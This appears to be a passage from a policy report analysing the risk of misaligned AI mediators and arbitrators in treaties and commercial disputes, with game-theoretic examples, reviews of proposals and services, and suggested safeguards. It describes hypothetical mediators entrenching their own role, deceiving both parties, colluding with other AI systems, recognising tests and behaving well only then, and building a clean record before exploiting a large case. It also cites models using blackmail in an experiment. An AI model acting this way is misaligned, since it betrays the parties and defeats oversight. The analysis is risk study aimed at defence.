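A milder version of the danger needs neither superhuman AI nor a conspiracy. Suppose two rival states ask one AI system to help them agree on a limit to their missiles, and the system wants to keep and extend its influence. The argument, in this report's own formulation, runs as follows:

1. Both states disclose their limits and fears to the mediator.
2. Many different treaties would leave both states better off than no treaty.
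3. The mediator proposes one that gives it a continuing role, for example as monitor or as drafter of amendments.
4. Each state comes to know the other mainly through the mediator's reports.
5. As the states rely more on the mediator, leaving costs them more.

By the end, the mediator has influence over two governments that neither meant to give it and neither can easily take back.

However, states may not be candid. Kydd (2003) points out in *Which Side Are You On?* that a state with a reason to bluff to its rival has the same reason to bluff to a mediator who will pass the bluff on. But mediators have other sources, including research, conversations with third parties and sometimes their own intelligence services. An AI could also infer a lot from what a state says, as the Habermas Machine did from a single paragraph. It doesn't need to know each side's exact limits, as long as it can find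 terms both will sign.

The mediator has more choice when the terms acceptable to each state overlap more. If one state would accept any limit of 300 missiles or more, and the other any limit up to 500, there are 201 limits both would accept. If the inspectors could come from the two armies, a neutral country or the AI itself, there are 603 possible treaties, and both states would sign any of them provided neither cares much who inspects. Rivals on the edge of war may have far fewer acceptable treaties, which would give the mediator less opportunity to favour itself.

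Both governments would have lawyers, generals and AI advisers read the draft before signing. They would probably catch a clause that gave the mediator command of the missiles. A clause that made it the treaty's monitor is harder to object to, because it may be a good idea. Neither state wants the other's officers inside its bases, and the AI already knows the treaty and both sides' concerns, so an expert could understand the clause and still recommend it. The draft also doesn't show what other treaties the mediator could have proposed, so a government should ask for several drafts, or for one from a different mediator. Advisers that run on the same model as the mediator would be a weak check, since they may share its preferences.

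The claim that each state will see the other through the mediator's reports is the easiest to doubt, because large states have spies and satellites. In *AI 2027*, officials considering an arms control treaty reason that major data centres are hard to miss. But satellite images don't show which model a data centre is running or whether a government would use its missiles. A state's own intelligence is also less protection if AI analyses it, as Agent-5 does for the United States in the race ending.

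If each state has its own AI, those systems might expose a dishonest mediator instead of joining it. An adviser that reported a rival system's misconduct could earn its government's trust, whereas a failed conspiracy could get both systems shut down. To conspire, the systems would have to recognise each other's intentions, communicate unnoticed and enforce a deal. They can do this in the scenario, but there is little real evidence for these abilities. The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated, but most ran on the same model and all were trying to pass the same test, so they are weak evidence of how systems from rival countries would behave. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a follow-up scenario, starts with three American companies only a month apart, which would add systems that might conspire or inform on one another. Even an honest warning might not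 be believed. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, the Chinese government does not believe the Americans.

Finally, a treaty could limit the mediator's role to five years, but this helps only if the states can do without the mediator afterward. Suppose the treaty is worth 10 a year to each state under an honest mediator, and having no treaty is worth 4. The mediator can then divert almost 6 of each state's 10 before a well-informed state would leave. If the states dismiss their own inspectors and lose the habit of talking directly, leaving may be worth only 1 at renewal, and the mediator can divert almost 9. A state that spends 0.5 a year on keeping its inspectors would preserve its alternative to the treaty, although this will look like a waste of money while the mediator behaves well.

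These objections make the argument much weaker for two great powers than for companies or for small states with little intelligence of their own. The argument also needs every step to hold. If each had a 70 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance that all of them held would be about 17 per cent. But a mediator could do harm without completing every step. If it reached only the third, it could still be paid to monitor a treaty that a cheaper human inspectorate would have monitored better.

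### When a mediator wants only peace

Kydd shows that a mediator whose only stake in a dispute is a wish to prevent war has a reason to mislead both sides. Choosing such a mediator is a natural safeguard, but it would not remove the risk of deception.

In 1982, after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, tried to mediate. His envoy told the Argentine leader, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight unless there was a settlement. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." The warning was true, but Haig sympathised with Britain and would have had a reason to give it even if it were false. Kydd argues that a neutral mediator has this problem too.

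In his model, State A holds 60 per cent of a region and State B holds the other 40. If they fought, A would expect to end up with 40 per cent of the region and suffer losses worth 30 per cent of it. B would expect to end up with 60 per cent, but only B knows how large its losses would be. A considers any figure from 0 to 40 per cent equally likely. B would rather fight than keep its current share if its losses would be below 20 per cent, and A puts the chance of that at one half.

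A makes a single offer, which B accepts or answers with war. If A tries to keep x per cent of the region, where x is between 40 and 60, B fights whenever its cost is below x − 40. The chance of this is (x − 40)/40. A gets x if B accepts and the equivalent of 10 if there is a war, so on average it gets

x − (x − 40)(x − 10)/40

This is highest at x = 45, so A offers B 55 per cent of the region. The risk of war is then 5/40, or 12.5 per cent.

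Now add a mediator who has evidence about whether B is willing to fight, and whose evidence is right 60 per cent of the time. If A believes a warning that B will probably fight, its best offer rises to 58.3 per cent. If A believes that B will probably back down, it offers only 50. These parameters are Kydd's, and the offers and risks follow from his formulas. The risk of war, given the mediator's evidence and what it tells A, is:

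| The mediator's evidence | Tells A that B will back down | Tells A that B will fight |
|---|---|---|
| B will probably back down | 20% | 3.3% |
| B will probably fight | 30% | 5% |

In both rows, the warning makes war less likely because it leads A to offer more. A mediator that cares only about peace will therefore give the warning whatever its evidence shows. If A understands this, it learns nothing from the warning and offers 55 per cent as before, so the risk of war stays at 12.5 per cent.

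A mediator that partly shares A's interests is more believable. If war would be as bad for the mediator as for A, the mediator does best by being honest when it cares between about 0.78 and 1.38 times as much as A does about A's share of the region. Below that range, it exaggerates the danger to get a settlement. Above it, the mediator plays the danger down because it wants A to risk war to keep more land than A would choose to.

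Honest advice does not always reduce the risk of war. With these figures, it raises the risk to 20 per cent as often as it lowers it to 5, so the average is still 12.5 per cent. A gains a little because it can adjust its offers. If B's cost could be anywhere up to 60, honest advice would lower the average risk from 25 to about 22 per cent.

Kydd's example of a believable mediator is the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin. In June 1999, during NATO's bombing over Kosovo, he met the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, in Belgrade. The Russians, who were known to favour Serbia, told Milosevic to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms. Kydd acknowledges a rival account, in which Russia no longer shared Milosevic's aims and the invasion threat mattered little. He also cites a study of crises between 1918 and 1988 in which states that had started a crisis did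 worse when the mediator was their ally. The result fits his theory, but many of the mediators were great powers that could have bribed or threatened their allies into giving way.

Bias does not help with everything a mediator does. *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (Kydd, 2006) examines mediators who try to persuade two sides to trust each other. If they meet only once, mediators who favour one side or care only about cooperation are ineffective. To be credible, a mediator has to care about the issue, prefer a moderate outcome and not be too averse to conflict. *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* (Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues) suggests that democratic governments can also gain credibility because they have more to lose from deceiving the parties, as a free press is more likely to expose them.

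### What Kydd's model implies for an AI

A developer that rewards an AI for securing peace deals could give it the same incentive as Kydd's neutral mediator. If State A trusted the AI completely, a false warning would cut the risk of war from 20 to 3.3 per cent, but A would give up an extra 8.3 per cent of the region without knowing why. Some people would consider this a good trade-off, although A never agreed to it.

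The threat of exposure may not deter the AI much, because once A has made the larger offer and B has accepted, nobody finds out whether B would have fought over a smaller one. To show that the AI lied, investigators would need its record of what it knew when it gave the warning.

One advantage an AI might have over a human mediator is that it could commit to a fixed rule. Kydd criticises earlier theories that treat the mediator as a machine following such a rule. To make honesty worthwhile for the parties, the rule must sometimes allow a conflict that the mediator knows enough to prevent, and Kydd doubts that a real mediator who wants peace would stick to it. A simple program in sealed hardware could stick to it, but a language model in the same hardware might not.

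Kydd assumes that the mediator prefers at least some agreements to a breakdown, so the model also leaves out misaligned mediators that benefit from conflict. If A believed such a mediator, one false assurance that B would back down could raise the risk of war from 5 to 30 per cent. A careful government would therefore want to know whether a mediator favours one side and what it gains if the talks fail.

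### AI in diplomacy in autumn 2026

The United States and China have begun talks about AI. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping ended their September summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement. But the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a direct channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House promised the next exchange by November, and the Chinese government confirmed the plan a day later (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

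On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he wanted the two countries to use the dialogue to share methods for testing advanced models before release, keep human judgement in command and prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations on its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military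 AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. It is unclear whether the separate exchange planned for November has taken place. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

Each measure would address part of the danger. A direct channel would let the governments compare what an intermediary had told each of them. The Shenzhen understanding, if both sides kept to it, would rule out the step in the race ending where the US military takes humans out of its decisions. But it would not prevent a general from approving whatever an AI recommends. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations.

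These talks are about AI, and the reports describe people conducting them. The reports don't show whether any government already uses an AI system to mediate a dispute. Officials could be privately consulting AI about what to offer or how to word a clause, and a government would have good reason to keep that secret from the other side.

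## The proposals to promote AI mediation

Several researchers and companies openly want AI to help with more negotiations and disputes, though it is unclear whether any government uses an AI mediator yet. They expect AI to help people reach agreements they now miss, including agreements about AI itself. Wider use would also let a misaligned system hear more secrets and draft more terms. Whether promoting AI mediation does more good than harm depends on how much it increases use and how much it improves the systems people use.

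### Putting protective technologies first

Some supporters of AI mediation follow a version of differential technological progress, the strategy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the idea in 2002 under the name differential technological development. It is useful when nobody can prevent a dangerous technology but people can influence which technologies arrive first. Suppose that by 2035 cheap equipment will let small groups make deadly viruses, and that a broad vaccine will not be ready until 2038. Finishing the vaccine four years early would make it available before the equipment, even if nobody could delay the equipment.

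Mediation is harder than a vaccine to classify as beneficial, because the skills that help two AI companies agree on safety tests would also help two manufacturers fix prices. *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, a call for research proposals from the Cooperative AI Foundation, treats it as an open question how far the beneficial skills can be developed separately. It also distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do. A mediator's ability to find terms that both sides will sign is different from its tendency to choose fair terms among them. Funding that improved only the ability would make an honest mediator more useful, but it would also make a misaligned one more dangerous.

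### Mediators as an aid to honesty

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) looks for technologies that help people cooperate more than they help people threaten or deceive one another. It suggests that trusted mediators may be one, along with reputation systems, hardware that can verify observations, and norms against lying. The paper makes this suggestion in a single sentence and doesn't argue for it, but the parts dispute suggests a reason. The two firms would not have told each other their limits, and they found a price because they told the mediator. However, they told the mediator because they trusted it, and a dishonest one could have obtained the same admissions.

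Dafoe and colleagues also propose a broader hypothesis, that large and widely shared improvements in people's ability to cooperate tend to make the world better off. They give three arguments:

- Cooperation by definition benefits those who cooperate, and any harm to outsiders is a side effect that will often be smaller.
- Better skills at coercion tend to cancel out when everyone has them, as when two chess players train equally hard, whereas better skills at cooperation add up.
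- Over the history of life and of human societies, large cooperative groups have tended to do better than small parasitic ones.

The argument about coercion is the least convincing when applied to a mediator. Two firms that both become better at bluffing may end up where they started, but if a mediator becomes better at deception, neither firm has a matching advantage. An AI adviser for each firm could restore some of the balance, as long as neither adviser runs on the same model as the mediator.

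Dafoe and colleagues name three kinds of harm. Cooperation can hurt outsiders, as when criminals use reputation systems on the dark web or companies' pricing software learns to collude. Cooperative skills can also be used to coerce people, since someone who understands your needs also understands your weaknesses. And cooperation can be hard to separate from coercion, because groups often sustain cooperation by punishing cheats and learn it by competing with other groups.

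These harms do not include a mediator pursuing goals of its own, probably because of how Dafoe and colleagues define their field. They call alignment a "vertical" problem, between one person and the machine that serves them, and place it largely outside Cooperative AI. They focus on the "horizontal" problem of getting several parties with different aims to work together, and take everyone's preferences as given. A mediator faces both problems, because it serves two parties who want different things and each of them needs it to have the right goals. Researchers in alignment and in Cooperative AI could each reasonably assume that the other field was dealing with misaligned mediators.

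### Forethought's neutral systems

Forethought, an organisation that researches how society can prepare for advanced AI, gives the most detailed designs in *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* (2026). It hopes to find and speed up only the kinds of coordination technology that help people defend themselves more than they help people do harm, and says it is not yet confident which those are. Three of the paper's six main proposals would give an AI some or all of a mediator's privileges.

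In automated negotiation, each party would have an AI delegate that learns what the party wants. The delegates would negotiate through a neutral mediator, a system run by a trusted third party. The mediator would receive private information from every side, keep it confidential and search for terms that all the parties will like. For higher-stakes negotiations, Forethought imagines cryptographic protection and open code. It accepts that parties will sometimes gain by misleading the mediator, as Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem implies, and hopes to make such opportunities rare or hard to spot.

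An arbitrator, unlike a mediator, decides the dispute. Forethought imagines standard contract clauses that send disputes to an AI arbitrator. The system would read the contract, collect records, interview each party and simulate a debate between reasonable points of view. It would then explain its decision and perhaps release money from a deposit automatically.

Confidential monitoring would let one organisation prove something to another without showing it the files. The two would hire an AI auditor and agree on its questions. The auditor would read the first organisation's data and report its conclusions to both. The auditor's operator would then delete the data. Two AI companies could use this to check that neither was training a forbidden model.

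One of the first monitoring projects Forethought suggests is a system that tries to detect whether its environment is real or counterfeit. An AI auditor needs this skill because a dishonest company might show it fake records. But the same skill would help a misaligned mediator recognise when a dispute had been staged to test it, and behave well until the test was over.

Forethought discusses potential harms at length. Companies could collude against the rest of society, criminals could organise more easily, and a small group could plot a coup. People might become more selfish if automatic enforcement replaced the social pressure to behave well. Rich organisations might get the tools first, and systems that match people with potential partners could expose private data to governments or corporations.

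Forethought does not list a misaligned mediator either, although it raises two related problems. It says that deeply aligning a delegate with a person's best interests is still unsolved, and that the fairness and neutrality its full arbitration system needs are not attainable today. It presents both as technical challenges to building a good product, and does not consider that a system with undetected goals could use the role to gain influence.

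Participants in a discussion that the Cooperative AI Foundation reported in October 2025 came slightly closer to describing the risk of a misaligned mediator. They warned that AI tools for public deliberation might influence decisions inappropriately, for example because of biases in their training data. Their other two concerns were malevolent or fanatical people and the possible benefit to authoritarian regimes.

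Most of these warnings are about people misusing a mediator that works as intended, and the remedies may conflict with protecting against a misaligned mediator. To stop clients from colluding, an operator might let the AI keep records of their private conversations and report suspicious ones. That would give a misaligned AI a memory, which a sealed mediator lacks, and a reason to contact the authorities about its clients.

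### The case for promotion

People fail to make many agreements that would benefit them. Even with the best possible procedure, the guarded buyer and seller in Myerson and Satterthwaite's example lose about 16 per cent of what they could gain. Other agreements fail because they would cost too much to enforce. A small firm that would have to spend $15,000 to enforce a $10,000 contract may refuse to sign it with a stranger, but might sign if reliable arbitration cost $500. Dafoe and colleagues give much larger examples, such as preparing for pandemics. Countries would benefit from sharing data about outbreaks and pooling medical supplies, but each may fear that the others will hide an outbreak or keep their supplies in a crisis.

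Forethought's most important argument is about AI development itself. Each developer might prefer that everyone slowed down, yet keep racing because it expects the others to race. This resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma. To slow down together, the companies need terms they can all accept and a way to check compliance. Forethought thinks that some coordination technology may be close to necessary for a safe transition to more powerful AI. If that is right, the harm from having no good mediator could be much larger than the harm from the biased settlements in the earlier examples.

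This argument is partly circular. Developers would want an agreement to slow down because they cannot be sure that their most advanced models are aligned, yet they might use one of those models to draft or monitor the agreement. They could avoid some of the circularity by using an older, less capable model, or a simple program that tracks only chip counts and electricity use, but such a monitor would be less able to interpret its data.

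Dafoe and colleagues add that starting early helps, because cooperation depends on habits, standards and institutions that are hard to change later. For instance, a rule that every AI mediator must keep a complete record would be easier to introduce before thousands of firms had signed contracts that didn't require one. But starting early can also establish a bad standard, so the argument supports early research more than early sales of AI mediators.

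Finally, Forethought argues that these technologies are so useful that someone will almost certainly build them. It expects that if careful people stay out, others will build them with less thought about the risks. The early commercial services allow a partial check of this claim.

### Two commercial services

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that runs private dispute resolution in the United States, launched its AI Arbitrator in November 2025. According to National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026), the tool handles two-party construction disputes that need no witnesses and involve no more than $25,000. The association says it trained the tool on more than 1,500 earlier awards. The tool summarises each side's claims and evidence, and the parties correct the summaries. It then analyses the main issues and drafts a decision for a human arbitrator to revise.

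According to *AI Arbitrator*, the American Arbitration Association's page for customers, a human always decides the case and both parties must choose the process. The association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) give the AI a larger role, because parties who choose the process consent to the AI making a preliminary decision, which the human then reviews. The parties see the final award but not the AI's draft or its analysis of the main issues, so they cannot tell how much the human changed.

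Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026) adds that the AI selects the human arbitrator from the association's list, though the parties can object to the appointment. Nothing suggests that the AI chooses badly, but an AI that picks its own reviewer could weaken the main safeguard if it learned which reviewers rarely make changes. Random selection would remove this risk with almost no downside.

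The association also offers a Resolution Simulator, which uses the same technology to show one party how an arbitrator might decide its case. Lawyers can use the result to prepare for settlement talks. If both parties used the simulator this way, the same model would shape what each expected to get without a settlement. If the model made one party too pessimistic about arbitration, it might accept worse terms than it needed to.

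Dyspute.ai offers mediation in which the parties make the final decision. The company explains in its January 2026 announcement, *Dyspute.ai Launches Adri V2, a 24/7 Asynchronous AI Mediation Platform*, that its AI mediator, Adri, questions each party and then makes the first settlement proposal. In each round, a party can vote on a proposal from Adri or make its own offer with AI assistance. Adri can therefore influence the terms even when the parties prefer to bargain directly. The platform also generates the settlement agreement and handles payment.

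The company 9to5 Docs names Dyspute.ai as the default mediator in the dispute clauses it writes into contracts for start-ups. If mediation fails, a third company arbitrates the dispute. Founders may accept such a clause along with dozens of others, long before they have a dispute or any reason to investigate the mediator. They can still reject its proposals, but using it is less of a choice for them than for the association's customers, because the association requires both parties to opt in.

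### How inevitable adoption looks

The American Arbitration Association's slides *Practical Exposure to AI*, presented in February 2026, describe AI as already widely used by parties and lawyers and call governance, not adoption, the core question. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the association's own AI arbitrator had not issued its first award as of March. That same month, Simson (2026), in *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator*, found that many lawyers were excited about the tool but reluctant to be the first to use it.

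The association says the tool reduces costs by 35 to 45 per cent and time by 20 to 25 per cent. National Law Review attributes these figures to early testing, so they may not reflect results for ordinary customers. Dyspute.ai's announcement contains no figures for completed mediations. If the savings are real, more people will probably use such services, since most people with a small dispute can't afford much else.

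Law could also slow adoption. As of May 2026, no court had ruled on whether an award produced with the AI Arbitrator was enforceable. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports that California had moved closer to prohibiting arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI. The evidence supports the claim that companies will offer AI mediation and arbitration whatever researchers do. It does not show when or whether people will use these services widely, so promotion could still make a difference in either direction.

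### Trust that grows with small disputes

Promoting AI mediation increases the number of disputes in which a misaligned mediator could do harm. It may also change which disputes people bring. The American Arbitration Association promised to add higher-value claims in 2026 when it announced its AI arbitrator in *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution*. National Law Review reports plans to add insurance disputes next, and later cases with several parties or parties in different countries.

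People may feel ready for AI mediation before the evidence justifies it. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports that, in a survey, arbitration professionals who regularly used AI trusted it significantly more than those who did not. People who already trusted AI may have been more willing to use it, so the survey may not support the title's implication that use creates trust. Even if use does create trust, users mostly experience speed and clear writing, and would rarely notice a small bias.

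A good record on small disputes is also weak evidence about large ones. Suppose a mediator handles 10,000 disputes worth $25,000 each. If it shifted 1 per cent of the value in every case, it would shift $2.5 million and risk discovery 10,000 times. If it handled all of those disputes honestly and then shifted 5 per cent of a single $100 million settlement, it would shift $5 million. A system able to plan that far ahead would have a reason to build a clean record first.

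The record could mislead people even if the mediator had no such plan. A model trained on simple construction cases might have learned to favour whichever side submits the better-organised documents. This might hardly matter in a $25,000 dispute between two builders, but it could matter a great deal in a large dispute between a multinational company and a village. Nobody would have seen the preference cause harm before then.

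### Many mediators with one fault

Suppose a country has 1,000 AI mediators, each with a 1 per cent chance of being misaligned. On average, ten will be misaligned, whether the mediators are independent systems or copies of one model. If they are independent, the actual number will usually be between four and 17, but if they are copies, it will be either zero or 1,000. Correlated failure is when many systems fail in the same way at once because they share a model or supplier.

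| 1,000 mediators | Average number misaligned | Chance that none are | Chance that at least half are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each an independent system | 10 | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 100 copies of each of ten independent models | 10 | 90.4% | About 1 in 40 million |
| All copies of one model | 10 | 99% | 1% |

If every misaligned mediator caused the same damage regardless of the others, the average loss would be the same in each row. In practice, 1,000 failures at once could be far more than 100 times as harmful as ten. After ten failures, clients could move to the other 990 mediators, and courts could handle the complaints. If all 1,000 failed, clients would have nowhere to move, and every court would receive complaints at the same time. The copies might also pursue the same goal in every dispute, for example by always favouring the companies that fund AI research.

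Correlated failure also makes bias harder to detect. If only one mediator gives suppliers $5,000 too much, an investigator can compare it with honest ones, but if they all do, the comparison shows no difference. After a few years, people may take the biased settlements as the normal price.

A single model has advantages, however. If each system has a 1 per cent chance of being faulty, there is a 99 per cent chance that nothing is wrong with a single model, whereas some failures are almost certain among 1,000 independent systems. Auditors could also spend their whole budget on one model, and a correction would reach every copy. Relying on one model therefore looks better when tests are reliable and failures are easy to reverse, and worse when a hidden fault could do permanent damage.

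Models from different suppliers are also unlikely to be fully independent, because developers train on much of the same text and use similar methods. In Anthropic's 2025 experiment, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which come from rival companies, used blackmail equally often. The chance that most of ten models would share a fault is probably far higher than 1 in 40 million.

### A test for promotion

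A simple formula puts these considerations together:

Net value = use × (benefit − chance of misalignment × harm)

Use is the number of disputes the AI mediates. Benefit is the parties' average gain over what they would otherwise have had, such as a human mediator, a lawsuit or no agreement. Harm is the average damage per dispute if the mediator is misaligned. Promotion helps if it raises the net value.

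These numbers are invented. In a small dispute, an AI mediator provides $1,000 of benefit, and a misaligned one does $10,000 of harm. In a large dispute, the benefit is $20,000 and the harm is $2 million. The harm grows faster than the benefit because most of the benefit is saved fees, which do not rise in proportion to the amount at stake. The chance of misalignment is 2 per cent at first, and promotion doubles the number of disputes.

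| Situation | Disputes | Chance of misalignment | Net value per dispute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small disputes, no promotion | 10,000 | 2% | $800 | $8 million |
| Small disputes, promotion only adds users | 20,000 | 2% | $800 | $16 million |
| Large disputes, no promotion | 1,000 | 2% | −$20,000 | −$20 million |
| Large disputes, promotion only adds users | 2,000 | 2% | −$20,000 | −$40 million |
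| Large disputes, promotion with better checking | 2,000 | 1.5% | −$10,000 | −$20 million |
| Large disputes, promotion with much better checking | 2,000 | 0.5% | $10,000 | $20 million |

For small disputes, promotion helps even if it only adds users, because each use is worth more than its expected harm. For large disputes, adding users alone doubles the loss. Better checking that reduces the chance of misalignment to 1.5 per cent exactly offsets the wider use, and a lower chance makes promotion an improvement. The mediators are worth using for large disputes only if the chance is below 1 per cent, the benefit divided by the harm.

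Forethought's argument is much stronger if the use of AI mediators will grow quickly without promotion. Suppose people would bring 1,900 large disputes to AI mediators anyway, for a total of −$38 million. If promotion adds another 100 disputes and reduces the chance of misalignment to 1.5 per cent, the total becomes −$20 million, so promotion is clearly worthwhile. The AI Arbitrator's slow start is weak evidence that use will not grow quickly on its own.

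Supporters could also pay for better checking without encouraging anyone to use the systems. With 1,000 large disputes and a 1.5 per cent chance of misalignment, the total would be −$10 million, which is better than any outcome in the table at that level of safety. The Cooperative AI Foundation's call for evaluation methods is an example of such funding. But good test results would probably attract some users, and if this doubled the number of disputes, the improvement would disappear.

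The formula depends on the chance of misalignment, which nobody knows. Running a model many times does not measure it directly, because the good behaviour of 1,000 copies is evidence about only one model. The formula also uses averages, so it treats a 1 per cent chance of a $20 billion disaster like a certain loss of $200 million. Most people would want a stricter test for a treaty between rival states, where some losses would be permanent.

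### Conditions on promotion

Supporters usually recommend starting with disputes where little is at stake. The Cooperative AI Foundation's participants wanted to move towards more important uses as the tools matured and gained support. Forethought suggests practising on disputes such as one over the office thermostat. Starting this way limits the damage from ordinary errors while people learn, and on the invented numbers above, low-stakes disputes are also where AI mediators do the most good. But a system that behaves differently when more is at stake would pass this stage, so each increase in the stakes should require new tests on disputes with that much at stake.

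Forethought proposes giving an AI all the material in a real arbitration and having it reach its own conclusion while human arbitrators decide the case as usual. Researchers could then study the AI's judgement in a $100 million dispute without letting it affect the result. The AI would have to be unaware that its conclusion had no effect, which might be hard to arrange if the model was good at recognising tests.

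Several suppliers would protect against correlated failure only if they used different models. Ten mediation companies could all rent the same model, so each would have to disclose which one it used and when it changed. Two firms in a large dispute could also ask mediators with different models for separate proposals. If one suggested $1.5 million and the other $1.3 million, the firms would know to ask why. More suppliers would also mean more models to audit, and a small supplier might afford only shallow tests.

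Companies could publish test results in a standard format, possibly modeled on CoopEval's "mechanism cards". A useful card for an AI mediator would show how its proposals change when testers swap the parties' names, how it divides the gains between buyers and sellers, and how often it correctly reports that no acceptable settlement exists. It would also list the number of trials, the size of the disputes and who ran the tests. Independent testers should keep some of the test disputes secret so that developers can't train a model to pass them. Such a card would expose consistent biases, but it could not show that the mediator had no hidden goal.

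Forethought's design and the association's service both include a right to appeal to a human, though in different forms. In the association's service, a human reviews every case. Critics quoted by National Law Review worry that arbitrators may rely too much on the AI's analysis. The association could investigate this by publishing how often arbitrators change the AI's draft and occasionally giving them a draft with a deliberate error to see whether they notice.

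In Forethought's design, a party that objects to a decision first pays a small fee for an automated system to reconsider it in more depth. For a larger fee, human auditors take part, and the dispute can eventually go to court. If the automated review used the original model, it would probably repeat the original bias. An appeal also requires a party to suspect that something went wrong. Forethought's random audits don't depend on suspicion, but they need many cases. Under the assumptions used earlier for sealed models, detecting a bias of $5,000 takes 196 comparable disputes. If auditors examined one dispute in 20, the mediator would handle about 3,920 before the auditors had enough cases.

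Appeals fit mediation less well than arbitration. A mediated settlement is an agreement both parties signed, so there is no decision to overturn, and courts seldom reopen a settlement merely because one side could have got better terms. A review before signing would be a more useful safeguard. In a large dispute, each party could have a few days to show the draft to a human adviser who had taken no part in the mediation, and the two advisers could compare what the AI had told their clients.
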